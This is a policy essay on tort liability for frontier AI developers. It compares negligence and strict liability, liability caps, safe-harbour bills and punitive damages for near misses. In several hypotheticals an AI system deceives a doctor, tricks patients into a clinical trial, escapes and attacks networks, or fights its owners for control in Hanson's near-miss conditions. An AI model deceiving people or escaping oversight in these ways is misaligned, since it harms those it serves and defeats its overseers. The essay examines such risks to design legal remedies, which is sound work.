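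Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build products. He would add a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which sometimes lets a claimant rely on the way a product failed without identifying the exact fault. A drafter who chooses negligence should probably include such a doctrine or put the burden of proof on the developer. Otherwise courts may miss so many careless developers that negligence loses its advantage over strict liability.

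Such inferences don't always lead to compensation. When a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer carelessness because careful engineers can normally prevent that. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that AI can act in ways nobody intended even when its developers have taken every available measure. In that case the developer can rebut the inference by proving it took care, and the victim gets nothing.

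Ramakrishnan also warns that tort liability can be "actively perverse", because society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their systems. Under negligence, a developer who investigates a danger creates evidence that it could foresee the harm, which a sceptic who never investigates avoids. The rule in *Vaughan v. Menlove* partly solves this problem, since a court can find that a reasonable developer would have investigated, but the claimant would then have to show what the investigation would have found.

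### Product liability that is strict in name only

Whether strict product liability avoids these problems depends on the type of defect. If one phone battery leaves the factory with a damaged lining, it has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable without proof of fault. If every battery of that model overheats, the defect is in the design. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so misalignment will usually look like a design defect.

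American courts treat design defects much as they treat negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that "strict" product liability has drifted towards a negligence standard, and that the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that strict liability covered design defects, and the publication had to print a correction. His claim had been true for decades, but in 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise the law for judges, recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness instead. A drafter who writes "strict product liability" into a bill without defining a defect could make the same mistake as Ball.

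Product liability does have the advantage of focusing on the product itself, since the developer's practices are often hidden, according to a second article in Lawfare. A claimant might compare a misaligned system with a competitor's system that behaves well on the same task. But she still has to find an alternative design, which is much the same problem as naming a precaution. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes the lack of an identifiable defect as the alignment problem "viewed from a liability perspective".

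A new EU product liability directive applies from December 2026. Axios reports that the directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. A claim still requires a defect. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have let courts presume causation unless the defendant disproved it.

### What strict liability changes

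Under full strict liability, the claimant has to prove that the system caused her harm but does not have to identify a missing precaution or an alternative design. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts can apply this rule more easily because they do not have to decide what reasonable care required in a highly technical field.

The choice of rule also affects whether developers release a system at all. Suppose a release would earn a developer $300 million, and the best estimate of the expected harm is $400 million even with every reasonable precaution. A developer that takes those precautions owes nothing for the harm under negligence, so it releases the system. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it holds the system back if it accepts the estimate.

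A developer who thinks the risk is half as large expects to pay $200 million, so it releases the system under either rule. Strict liability lets the law influence the decision to release, but that decision still depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk.

Strict liability works best on developers who take the risk seriously. Weil points out that under negligence, a company benefits only from adopting established safety practices, whereas a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to invent better ones. That incentive is weaker for a developer that dismisses misalignment risk, because it expects to save little by preventing an accident it considers unlikely.

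### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

A court could apply strict liability without new legislation by classifying frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. The current Restatement, as given to students at Lewis & Clark Law School, requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be "one of common usage". If a court finds that both conditions are met, the developer is strictly liable for the resulting physical harm.

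Weil thinks the first condition could fit systems whose properties developers can neither predict nor control. No one yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so some danger remains even after a developer has done everything current knowledge allows. Henson (2024) also argues for strict liability in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, on the ground that the creators of AI admit they don't know what it can do.

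A sceptical developer would dispute the first condition in court. If LeCun is right that the recent incidents were preventable, reasonable care is enough and the activity is not abnormally dangerous. Judges have often reached that conclusion about other hazards, sometimes with little evidence. A judge would therefore have to reject the sceptic's general view of AI to impose strict liability on this ground, but could find negligence by deciding only that one precaution was worth its cost.

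Whether the second condition is met depends on how the court describes the activity, since using AI is now common but only a few companies train frontier models. The reason for the condition, Simons explains, is that when most people drive, they impose similar risks on one another, whereas someone who keeps a tiger endangers neighbours who impose no comparable risk in return. Frontier developers look more like the tiger's owner, while businesses that use off-the-shelf agents look more like drivers. Shavell (2024) considers the condition a serious policy mistake because it exempts common activities from strict liability however dangerous they are.

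Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. That objection is stronger under the older test for strict liability, which Sykes's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (2007) quotes. The factors judges weighed under that test included, as Simons notes, the activity's value to the community. The current Restatement drops that factor, but Restatements do not bind courts, and a judge who considers AI valuable may be reluctant to class it with dynamite under either version. Weil himself accepts that covering software development would extend the doctrine considerably. Calo's prediction seems the safer one for a drafter to rely on.

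Even if a court accepted the argument, the doctrine would leave gaps. It covers physical harm, so it would probably not help a company whose data an agent had stolen, or a man in Australia, mentioned by Axios, who allegedly lost his place in a fitness class when somebody else's agent hacked the booking system. Simons mentions another exception, for people who approach the dangerous activity to get some benefit from it, which a court might use to exclude a developer's own customers.

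Legislation can avoid these difficulties by imposing strict liability directly and defining the harms it covers. Developers can also learn from a statute what they will be liable for before they build anything, whereas courts can't announce a rule until a case reaches them.

### The burden on useful products

Ball objects that tort liability could halt the software industry's dynamism. He observes that many innovative products, including COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches, have developed where the law limits liability. That history shows that investors like legal protection, but not whether the products would have failed without it.

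Weil replies that strict liability discourages a product only when its expected harm approaches its benefits, which is when society should want caution. If the product is worth the risk, customers will pay a higher price for it. This works if the developer can collect enough of the benefit. Suppose a system would be worth $10 billion to its users and the rest of society and have an expected harm of $2 billion, but competition limits the developer's profit before liability to $1 billion. Society would gain from the release, yet a strictly liable developer would cancel it. Weil would address such cases with grants, tax credits and prizes, so lawmakers would have to pass subsidies as well as a liability rule.

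Strict liability could also move business towards the companies that worry least about misalignment, at least until one of them has a serious accident. Developers who accept the risk raise their prices or delay their products much more than sceptics do. Under negligence, developers who accept the risk can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so they are at less of a disadvantage.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different types of harm call for different rules. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would choose a rule by considering what risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects strict liability for AI financial advisers because the remaining risk is a fall in the market, which the advisers cannot control. Strict liability is better suited to an AI agent that injures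 a bystander, since the developer can redesign the agent and an insurer could cover the loss. One proposal in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* would protect certified systems from most lawsuits and apply strict liability to uncertified ones, a combination that might appeal to a sceptic.

### Matching the standard to the disbelief

The general case for applying negligence to sceptics has an exception for a developer who expects to notice and fix faults early. Such a developer expects a series of small failures. Under strict liability it would expect to pay for them, whereas under negligence it could expect others to bear the cost of those that occur despite reasonable care. The entries below are inferred from how the two rules work and assume that the developer's *b* is low but not close to zero.

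| What the developer believes | Standard likelier to change its conduct | Reason | What the standard would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI takeover cannot happen | Negligence | The court can require safeguards against smaller harms without settling the argument about takeover | Delaying or cancelling a system |
| The danger is far off | Negligence | Each new incident can raise the standard before the developer changes its mind | Dangers that appear without earlier incidents |
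| Developers will notice faults early and fix them | Strict liability | The developer expects small failures and would have to pay for all of them | Faults that a system conceals |
| Accidents happen only to careless rivals | Negligence, with specific required precautions | The developer already accepts that care prevents harm, and a specific list shows whether it is as careful as it thinks | Harm that occurs despite reasonable care |
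| The danger is real but the safeguards are useless | Negligence for safeguards, strict liability for release | The developer installs safeguards to avoid being found careless, and delays a release if it expects to pay for the harm | Research into better safeguards, if the developer doubts that any would work |

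## When damages exceed what the company can or must pay

The comparison of negligence and strict liability assumed that a liable developer would pay the whole judgment. But a serious accident could cost more than the developer owns, and lawmakers sometimes limit what a developer must pay even if it could afford more.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it may owe. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that judgment-proof injurers tend to take too little care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who is liable for a $100,000 accident loses only $30,000, so she has no financial reason to worry about the other $70,000.

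In Shavell's model, an injurer with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and care then rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, care jumps to the ideal level once the injurer's assets reach a threshold lower than the harm it could cause. Care jumps because an injurer who takes reasonable care is not liable.

Suppose a precaution costs $80 million and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Expected harm falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precaution is worth $500 million to society. But a developer that can pay only $50 billion treats the disaster as a $50 billion loss. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, so it declines. Under negligence, the developer is liable only if it skips the precaution, so taking it removes the full 0.2% chance of losing $50 billion. That saves the developer $100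 million in expected liability, so it takes the precaution.

If a statute caps liability at $16 billion, roughly the limit for American nuclear plants, the savings fall to $16 million and $32 million, and the developer declines under both rules. If *b* is 0.01, it declines with or without the cap.

| Most the developer would pay | Strict liability, *b* = 1 | Negligence, *b* = 1 | Strict liability, *b* = 0.01 | Negligence, *b* = 0.01 |
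|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (the full harm) | $500 million | $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion (all it can pay) | $50 million | $100 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $16 billion (a legal cap) | $16 million | $32 million | $160,000 | $320,000 |

The entries show the savings the developer expects from the $80 million precaution if courts always find the breach. Let *L* be the most the developer would have to pay, which is the smallest of the harm, the developer's ability to pay and the cap. The developer buys the precaution if *b* times *L* is above $80 billion under strict liability or $40 billion under negligence.

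Negligence again loses its advantage if courts can identify the disasters that would have happened even with the precaution, as half of them would have in this example. The precaution would then save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would not take it. *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers* likewise concludes that negligence is better only under some conditions, which do not always hold once courts consider causation.

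*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care when care costs money rather than effort, which reverses Shavell's ranking. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes a related effect. Care really costs less than it appears to for a company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway, because the money spent on it might otherwise go to victims. The effect is tiny for rare disasters, and in this example it reduces the real cost of the $80 million precaution by about $80,000.

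Limited assets also distort the decision to release a system. Shavell describes a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, suppose releasing the AI system is worth $200 million to the developer and to society. Under strict liability, the developer with $50 billion in assets skips the precaution. It then releases the system because it expects to pay only $100 million in damages, although the expected harm is $1 billion.

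### Why a cap matters less to a sceptic

Caps and insolvency weaken incentives most for developers who believe in the risk. Under strict liability, the $16 billion cap removes $34 million of the believer's $50 million saving. It removes only $340,000 of the sceptic's, and the sceptic would decline the precaution even without the cap. Even with $500 billion to lose, a developer needs a *b* above 0.16 under strict liability, or 0.08 under negligence, to buy the precaution. Below those levels, lifting a cap or making the company richer would not change the decision.

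The same limit applies to minimum asset requirements, one of the remedies that Shavell (2005) considers. A strictly liable believer would need $80 billion in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile, and requiring that much would exclude all but a few very large companies from the industry. Even under that rule, a developer with a *b* of 0.01 would not take the precaution.

A cap on liability can change what moderate sceptics do. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 and $200 billion to lose buys the precaution under either rule, but not with a $16 billion cap. Lawmakers should therefore not dismiss a cap's effect on precaution just because the most outspoken executives would ignore liability anyway.

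A cap also gives a sceptical developer's lenders and investors less reason to care about precautions. Suppose a bank has made an unsecured loan of $10 billion to the $50 billion developer. A $500 billion judgment would wipe out nearly all of the loan, so on the best estimate, halving the chance of the disaster is worth almost $10 million to the bank. With a $16 billion cap, the developer survives and repays the loan, so the bank has little reason to ask about precautions. An insurer, too, estimates only the losses it might have to cover. If the founder dismisses the risk, the most harmful effect of a cap may be that outsiders stop paying attention to it as well.

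### What leading developers could pay

Trout asks whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages, his estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In 2025 he thought such a bill was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought it could well bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might raise the money unless the disaster scared off their investors.

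The 2025 figures that Trout collected explain his doubts. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion, a tenth of the $20 billion judgment. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for that year, so the judgment would have equalled about eighteen months of its revenue. However, both companies were growing very fast and could probably pay more now.

Despite their revenue, neither company was profitable when Trout wrote, so neither had a surplus from which to pay victims. One report put OpenAI's 2024 loss at $5 billion, and the company's projections implied that it could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. Either company would probably have to borrow or sell shares to pay $20 billion, just after its accident had frightened lenders and investors.

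These figures support only a rough estimate. The four largest companies could pay $20 billion and probably much more. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to pay $20 billion with their investors' help, but Mistral probably could not. None could be relied on to pay $500 billion. Some have market values in the trillions, but a disaster of that size would lower their share prices just when they needed to sell shares to raise money.

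*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares the possible losses with those from Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman concludes that no AI company could cover a sufficiently large catastrophe alone. This is compatible with Trout's conclusion because Trout deliberately chose a loss that insurers could cover.

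Trout had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main distortion, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to overconfident founders. This is an intuition, but it agrees with the arithmetic, because having more assets to lose does little to change the behavior of a developer that sees little chance of losing them.

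He also points out that the standard model counts only a company's current assets. A company that expects to dominate a huge market would lose those future profits if it went bankrupt, so it has more reason to be careful than its current assets suggest. But a start-up that is losing money fast may worry more about falling behind its rivals than about a rare disaster. Expecting a government rescue would make it even less careful.

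### Subsidiaries, bankruptcy and small developers

Victims may be able to collect much less than a corporate group owns. A parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so it could put a risky system in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can hold the parent liable if it abuses this arrangement, but abuse is hard to prove. The same principle protects wealthy shareholders. The law would not usually require Musk to pay victims of his AI company, xAI, from his own fortune, though Trout thought his backing was one reason xAI was less likely to be judgment-proof.

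Businesses might respond to a tougher liability rule by looking for ways to limit their exposure, as oil shippers and cargo owners did in 1990 when it became clear that Congress would greatly increase liability for oil spills. The Wall Street Journal reported that at least one oil company had started moving the title to some of its oil elsewhere. A law could discourage AI companies from doing something similar by making any parent company that controls a system's development liable alongside its subsidiary.

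In bankruptcy, victims also compete with other creditors. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* explains that tort victims rank behind secured creditors, such as a bank with a mortgage on a building. If a developer has pledged its data centres and chips to lenders, the lenders are paid from those assets first. Victims could then have to share what remains with suppliers whose contracts the developer broke. The article also describes the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, which faced at least $40 trillion in potential tort liabilities. Under one plan, which the Supreme Court later rejected, some people who had suffered a potentially deadly addiction might have received $3,500.

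Small developers have the least to lose. Under strict liability, a company with $50 million would reduce its expected liability by only $50,000 by taking the $80 million precaution, even if it fully believed in the risk, and it could not afford the precaution anyway. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. A small company can release such a model worldwide and cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be misaligned. Victims might sue a richer business that deployed the model, but that business may not have been able to find the fault. If the developer is abroad, victims may have trouble collecting even the money it has.

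### Caps in nuclear power and oil

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to $15.0 billion and the total to $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether victims get more and where the money comes from.

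In return, reactor owners must accept all liability for damage to the public from a nuclear accident, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences. Victims therefore do not have to prove that anyone was careless or work out which supplier made the faulty part.

Most of the $16.3 billion comes from other companies. After the insurer has paid the first $500 million, the owner of the reactor that melted down pays at most $165.9 million per reactor it owns, the same limit as for every other reactor owner. It pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. An owner therefore has hardly any more financial reason to prevent a $15 billion accident than a $1 billion one. The $16 billion cap in the earlier example is harsher because the developer pays the full $16 billion itself.

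Nuclear companies have strong reasons to be careful besides liability. They need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a meltdown destroys an expensive plant. An AI developer needs no such licence and could keep selling its other models after an accident. If lawmakers copied the nuclear liability limits without the licensing, AI developers would have much weaker incentives to be careful than nuclear companies do.

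Insurers estimate the risk only in the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. That price implies at most about a one in 450 chance each year that the insurer will pay the full $500 million. The second layer has no comparable price because owners contribute to it only after an accident.

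Victims of the worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, got help quickly. By the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended evacuating pregnant women and families with young children from the area, insurance was available to them, and adjusters advanced money for living expenses. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million. No American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows how well the rest would work. The Fukushima disaster in Japan did over $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident involving three reactors, the American liability limit would be about $47.8 billion.

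The limits also vary with reactor size. For reactors below 100 megawatts, total liability is capped at $560 million, and the government pays any part of that amount that the required insurance does not cover. A smaller reactor usually contains less radioactive material, so a lower limit makes some sense, but the size of an AI company is a much poorer guide to the harm its system could do.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set a low cap on liability, with broad exceptions. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico for months. The Act made BP responsible for the whole clean-up but capped its liability for other damages, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety regulation.

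Under intense political pressure, BP promised not to rely on the cap and set up a $20 billion fund for claims and other costs. A federal judge found it grossly negligent in 2014. BP later put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, including clean-up and penalties, so the cap was a poor guide to what it would pay. Exceptions like these preserve some of the incentive to take care, but they also remove much of the certainty that a cap is supposed to give companies.

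### The case for a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends liability rules for AI modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims could claim only from the developer, up to a limit, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap keeps premiums affordable and the risk insurable, and that insolvency limits what victims can collect anyway. If lawmakers set the cap well above what developers could pay on their own and required insurance up to it, victims would get more than they could from a bankrupt company. He also suspects that raising the limit far beyond about $200 billion would lead to fewer releases rather than more care.

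This argument works well for small developers but is weaker for large ones, because insurers can cover only about $20 billion by Trout's own later estimate. A $20 billion cap backed by insurance would let victims collect more than they can now from a company like Mistral, but less from Alphabet. A $200 billion cap would preserve more of Alphabet's incentive, but insurers couldn't cover it.

A drafter can avoid this conflict by limiting how much insurance a developer must buy and requiring the developer to pay any further damages from its own assets. Insurers would still know the most they could lose, because their policies have limits even when the developer's liability does not. The difficulty of insuring a catastrophe is therefore a weak reason to cap what a rich developer owes.

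Another argument for caps is that they give investors certainty. Liability limits were crucial to starting the nuclear power industry, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the industry still considers them essential for new reactors. Critics call the limits an unjustified subsidy. The AI industry needs this help less, since it attracted enormous investment without a cap. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025.

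The best argument for a cap may be political. Developers might stop opposing strict liability if they knew the maximum they could owe. Victims of moderately large accidents would gain because they would no longer have to prove carelessness, and only victims of the largest accidents would lose.

A developer that dismisses the risk of catastrophe should ask for little in return for accepting strict liability. If it insists on a low cap on damages, it may take the risk more seriously than it admits, or it may fear that courts will blame it for harm it did not cause. Lawmakers can't easily tell which, and this complicates the negotiation. They could address the fear of being wrongly blamed with clear rules on causation, without reducing what the developer owes for harm it does cause.

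### Shields for AI developers

Several proposals would protect developers without imposing strict liability in exchange. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in the U.S. Senate. It would make developers immune from civil liability for errors their products make when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the specification that governs the product's behaviour and a description of how it trained and tested the product, and warn professionals about known limitations. Developers who acted recklessly would lose the immunity.

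The bill's immunity would cover few of the harms that misalignment could cause. If an AI system deceived a doctor who was using it to treat a patient, the developer might be immune, but a company could still sue if an escaped agent attacked its network. Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after discovering a new and material failure mode, and could lose immunity for harm that resulted from missing the deadline. A developer that never looks for misalignment is less likely to trigger this deadline. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the descriptions in these documents to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which helps only if some of those peers take misalignment seriously.

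Other proposals would give developers that pass an outside review a safe harbour, or conditional protection from liability. The California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules* describes a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that would create voluntary panels to test AI programs. In the same article, Dean Ball suggests that the industry could unite behind a federal standard shielding developers from most liability.

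A safe harbour could influence a sceptic more than liability does, because it also protects against lawsuits that the sceptic considers unfounded. Suppose the $50 billion developer has a *b* of 0.01 and expects ordinary lawsuits over a system to cost $120 million. If certification would prevent those lawsuits and the reviewers require the $80 million precaution, the developer takes the precaution. If the safe harbour covers only catastrophes, certification is worth at most about $1 million to the developer, so it doesn't seek certification.

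Protection from ordinary claims therefore gives lawmakers more to bargain with, but people with ordinary injuries would lose compensation. The reviewers would also have to test for misalignment. If developers could choose among competing reviewers, a developer that doubted misalignment risk would have reason to choose a reviewer that shared its doubts.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded developers from liability for the largest harms while leaving them liable for ordinary ones. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it as Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026. The shield applied only if a harm killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention,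 that would be a crime if a person did it. Such conduct includes much of what people fear from a misaligned agent.

A developer would have qualified for the bill's liability shield if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. It would have written the protocol itself and could have redacted trade secrets. The bill listed topics for the protocol to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no minimum level of safety. A developer that dismissed misalignment risk could therefore have promised little and complied easily, while a cautious one that promised a lot would have risked losing the shield by missing one of its own targets.

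The threshold also created an odd incentive. A developer whose agent did $900 million of property damage through such a crime could have owed the full amount, but could have owed nothing if the damage had been $1.1 billion.

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI's spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil thought near-total protection in return for such a weak requirement was "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior said proving intent in an AI case would be very hard.

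The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records several deadline extensions before the bill returned to the Assignments committee on May 22. On July 6 the governor signed a different bill, SB 315. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that it requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check that they follow them. The state enforces the law, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it gives private individuals no right to sue.

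In the $500 billion example, the Illinois shield would have eliminated a believing developer's saving from the precaution, which was $50 million under strict liability or $100 million under negligence. A sceptic with a *b* of 0.01 would have lost only $500,000 or $1 million of incentive. Yet the sceptic might have found the shield easier to keep. The bill did not define recklessness, which courts usually reserve for people who knew of a serious danger or knew facts that made it obvious. Honest disbelief, which did not save Menlove from liability for his haystack, could therefore have been a useful defence. A developer whose engineers had written memos about signs of misalignment could have lost its protection, while one whose founder sincerely thought the danger was science fiction might have kept it.

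## Charging for catastrophes that did not happen: punitive damages after near misses

Weil argues in Noema that even without a legal shield, ordinary liability does little to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Weil therefore wants courts to act earlier, after near misses, which are incidents that do limited harm but could have gone far worse. Courts would compensate the victims for that harm and add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

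The law already punishes people for some harm that didn't happen. As Weil told Filan, someone who attacks a person intending to kill him gets a longer sentence than someone who only meant to beat him up. Weil's proposal is unusual because a jury would calculate the punishment from the size and probability of the disaster that could have happened.

### From missing lawsuits to near misses

Economists usually justify punitive damages on the ground that some injurers escape liability, because their victims never learn who hurt them or lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 1998) proposes setting total damages at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer is held liable. If a company does $1 million of harm and has a one-in-four chance of being held liable, a court that holds it liable should award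 $4 million, of which $3 million is punitive. The company then pays $1 million on average, as it would if every victim sued and won.

This multiplier corrects for harms that never lead to a lawsuit, but it doesn't correct for a developer's disbelief in the risk. A developer that thinks the harm is a hundred times less likely than it is will still expect to pay a hundredth of the right amount. The multiplier also fails for the largest catastrophes. It divides by the chance that the developer will pay damages, which is zero for an extinction, so some other event has to trigger the payment.

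In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson suggested punitive damages for near misses. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. He reasoned that foom requires so many specific things to go wrong that milder versions, such as a system trying and failing to hide its plans, should be much more common. Developers who had to pay heavily for the milder versions would also work to prevent the worst one.

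Hanson would make developers strictly liable for

*D = (M + H) × F^k*,

where *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose *M* (more than zero) and *F* (more than one). The exponent *k* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

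Suppose an incident does $60 million of harm, *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3. If three conditions apply, the developer owes $1.89 billion. If the jury also finds the monitoring negligent, the bill rises to $5.67 billion. Hanson chose a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that the formula would limit it much. Several of the conditions are matters of degree, and Weil finds it arbitrary to weight them all equally.

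Hanson's idea appealed to people who disagree about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, said he "could see it actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. The blog post *foom liability*, a reply to Hanson, describes a first impression that the rule would amount to a near-total ban on AGI, but concludes that the rule is preferable to a pause in research.

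### Weil's formula

Weil published his own version in 2024 as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they can be expected to cause, including harm that no court could ever make them pay for directly. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives the punitive damages for one plaintiff as

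*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*.

- *S* is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- *N* is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that no court could practically compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm from the same conduct that courts could compensate.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
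- *EA* is the average of this elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

The clinical trial in which an AI system tricks patients into taking part shows why the elasticities matter. Weil considers this a lucky outcome. The system may have revealed its misalignment because it had narrow or short-term goals or didn't understand its situation well, but the developer could not have been sure of these limitations beforehand.

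Suppose the same system also makes ordinary dosing errors, which account for half of the expected compensable harm. Preventing the deception would do much to prevent a catastrophe (an elasticity of 0.8), while preventing the dosing errors would do little (0.2). The average elasticity is 0.5, so a deceived patient would receive 1.6 times her proportional share of the punitive damages, and a patient given the wrong dose would receive 0.4 times hers.

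*N* is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, estimate how likely it is that a system could take a particular route to catastrophe, and how likely it is that it would if it could. If there is a 2% chance that a system could carry out an attack that kills a million people, and a 1 in 200 chance that it would if it could, the risk from that route is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a lower bound for *N*, since evaluators will miss some routes. Evaluators could also consider general warning signs, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist being shut down.

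The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or deployed the system, using the information that the developer had or should have had. The near miss may suggest which routes to catastrophe deserve study, but Weil says it should not change the probabilities, because the developer could not have known about it in advance. Estimating the risk this way is hard in practice, since jurors who have just heard how an AI system tricked sick people may struggle to set that knowledge aside.

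### How large the awards would be

In the interview with Filan, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second $80 billion, so *N* is $81 billion.

A near miss that is certain to happen should carry $81 billion in punitive damages. If it has only a 50% chance of happening, the damages should be $162 billion, because the developer would otherwise expect to pay only half of what it should. If 300 patients then suffer $200,000 of harm each, their actual losses are $60 million, but the expected compensable harm at 50% odds was only $30 million. Dividing the $162 billion equally gives each patient $540 million in punitive damages, 2,700 times her compensation.

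A drafter should define *CT* carefully for this reason. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it by counting the harm the system has actually done. That would make *CT* $60 million in this example and halve the punitive damages to $81 billion, so a developer with a 50% chance of a near miss would expect to pay only about $40 billion.

Few companies could pay either amount. The table uses the $50 billion developer from the earlier examples and shows what happens as near misses become less likely.

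| Chance of a near miss | Award if *N* is $1 billion | Payment the developer should expect | Award if *N* is $81 billion | Payment the developer should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $162 billion | $25 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $810 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $500 million | $8.1 trillion | $500 million |

If *N* is $1 billion, the method works as long as the chance of a near miss is at least 2%. Below that, the award exceeds the developer's $50 billion. If *N* is $81 billion, the developer cannot pay in full even if a near miss is certain. Weil's method therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not solve it, and it works best for risks that are serious but not enormous.

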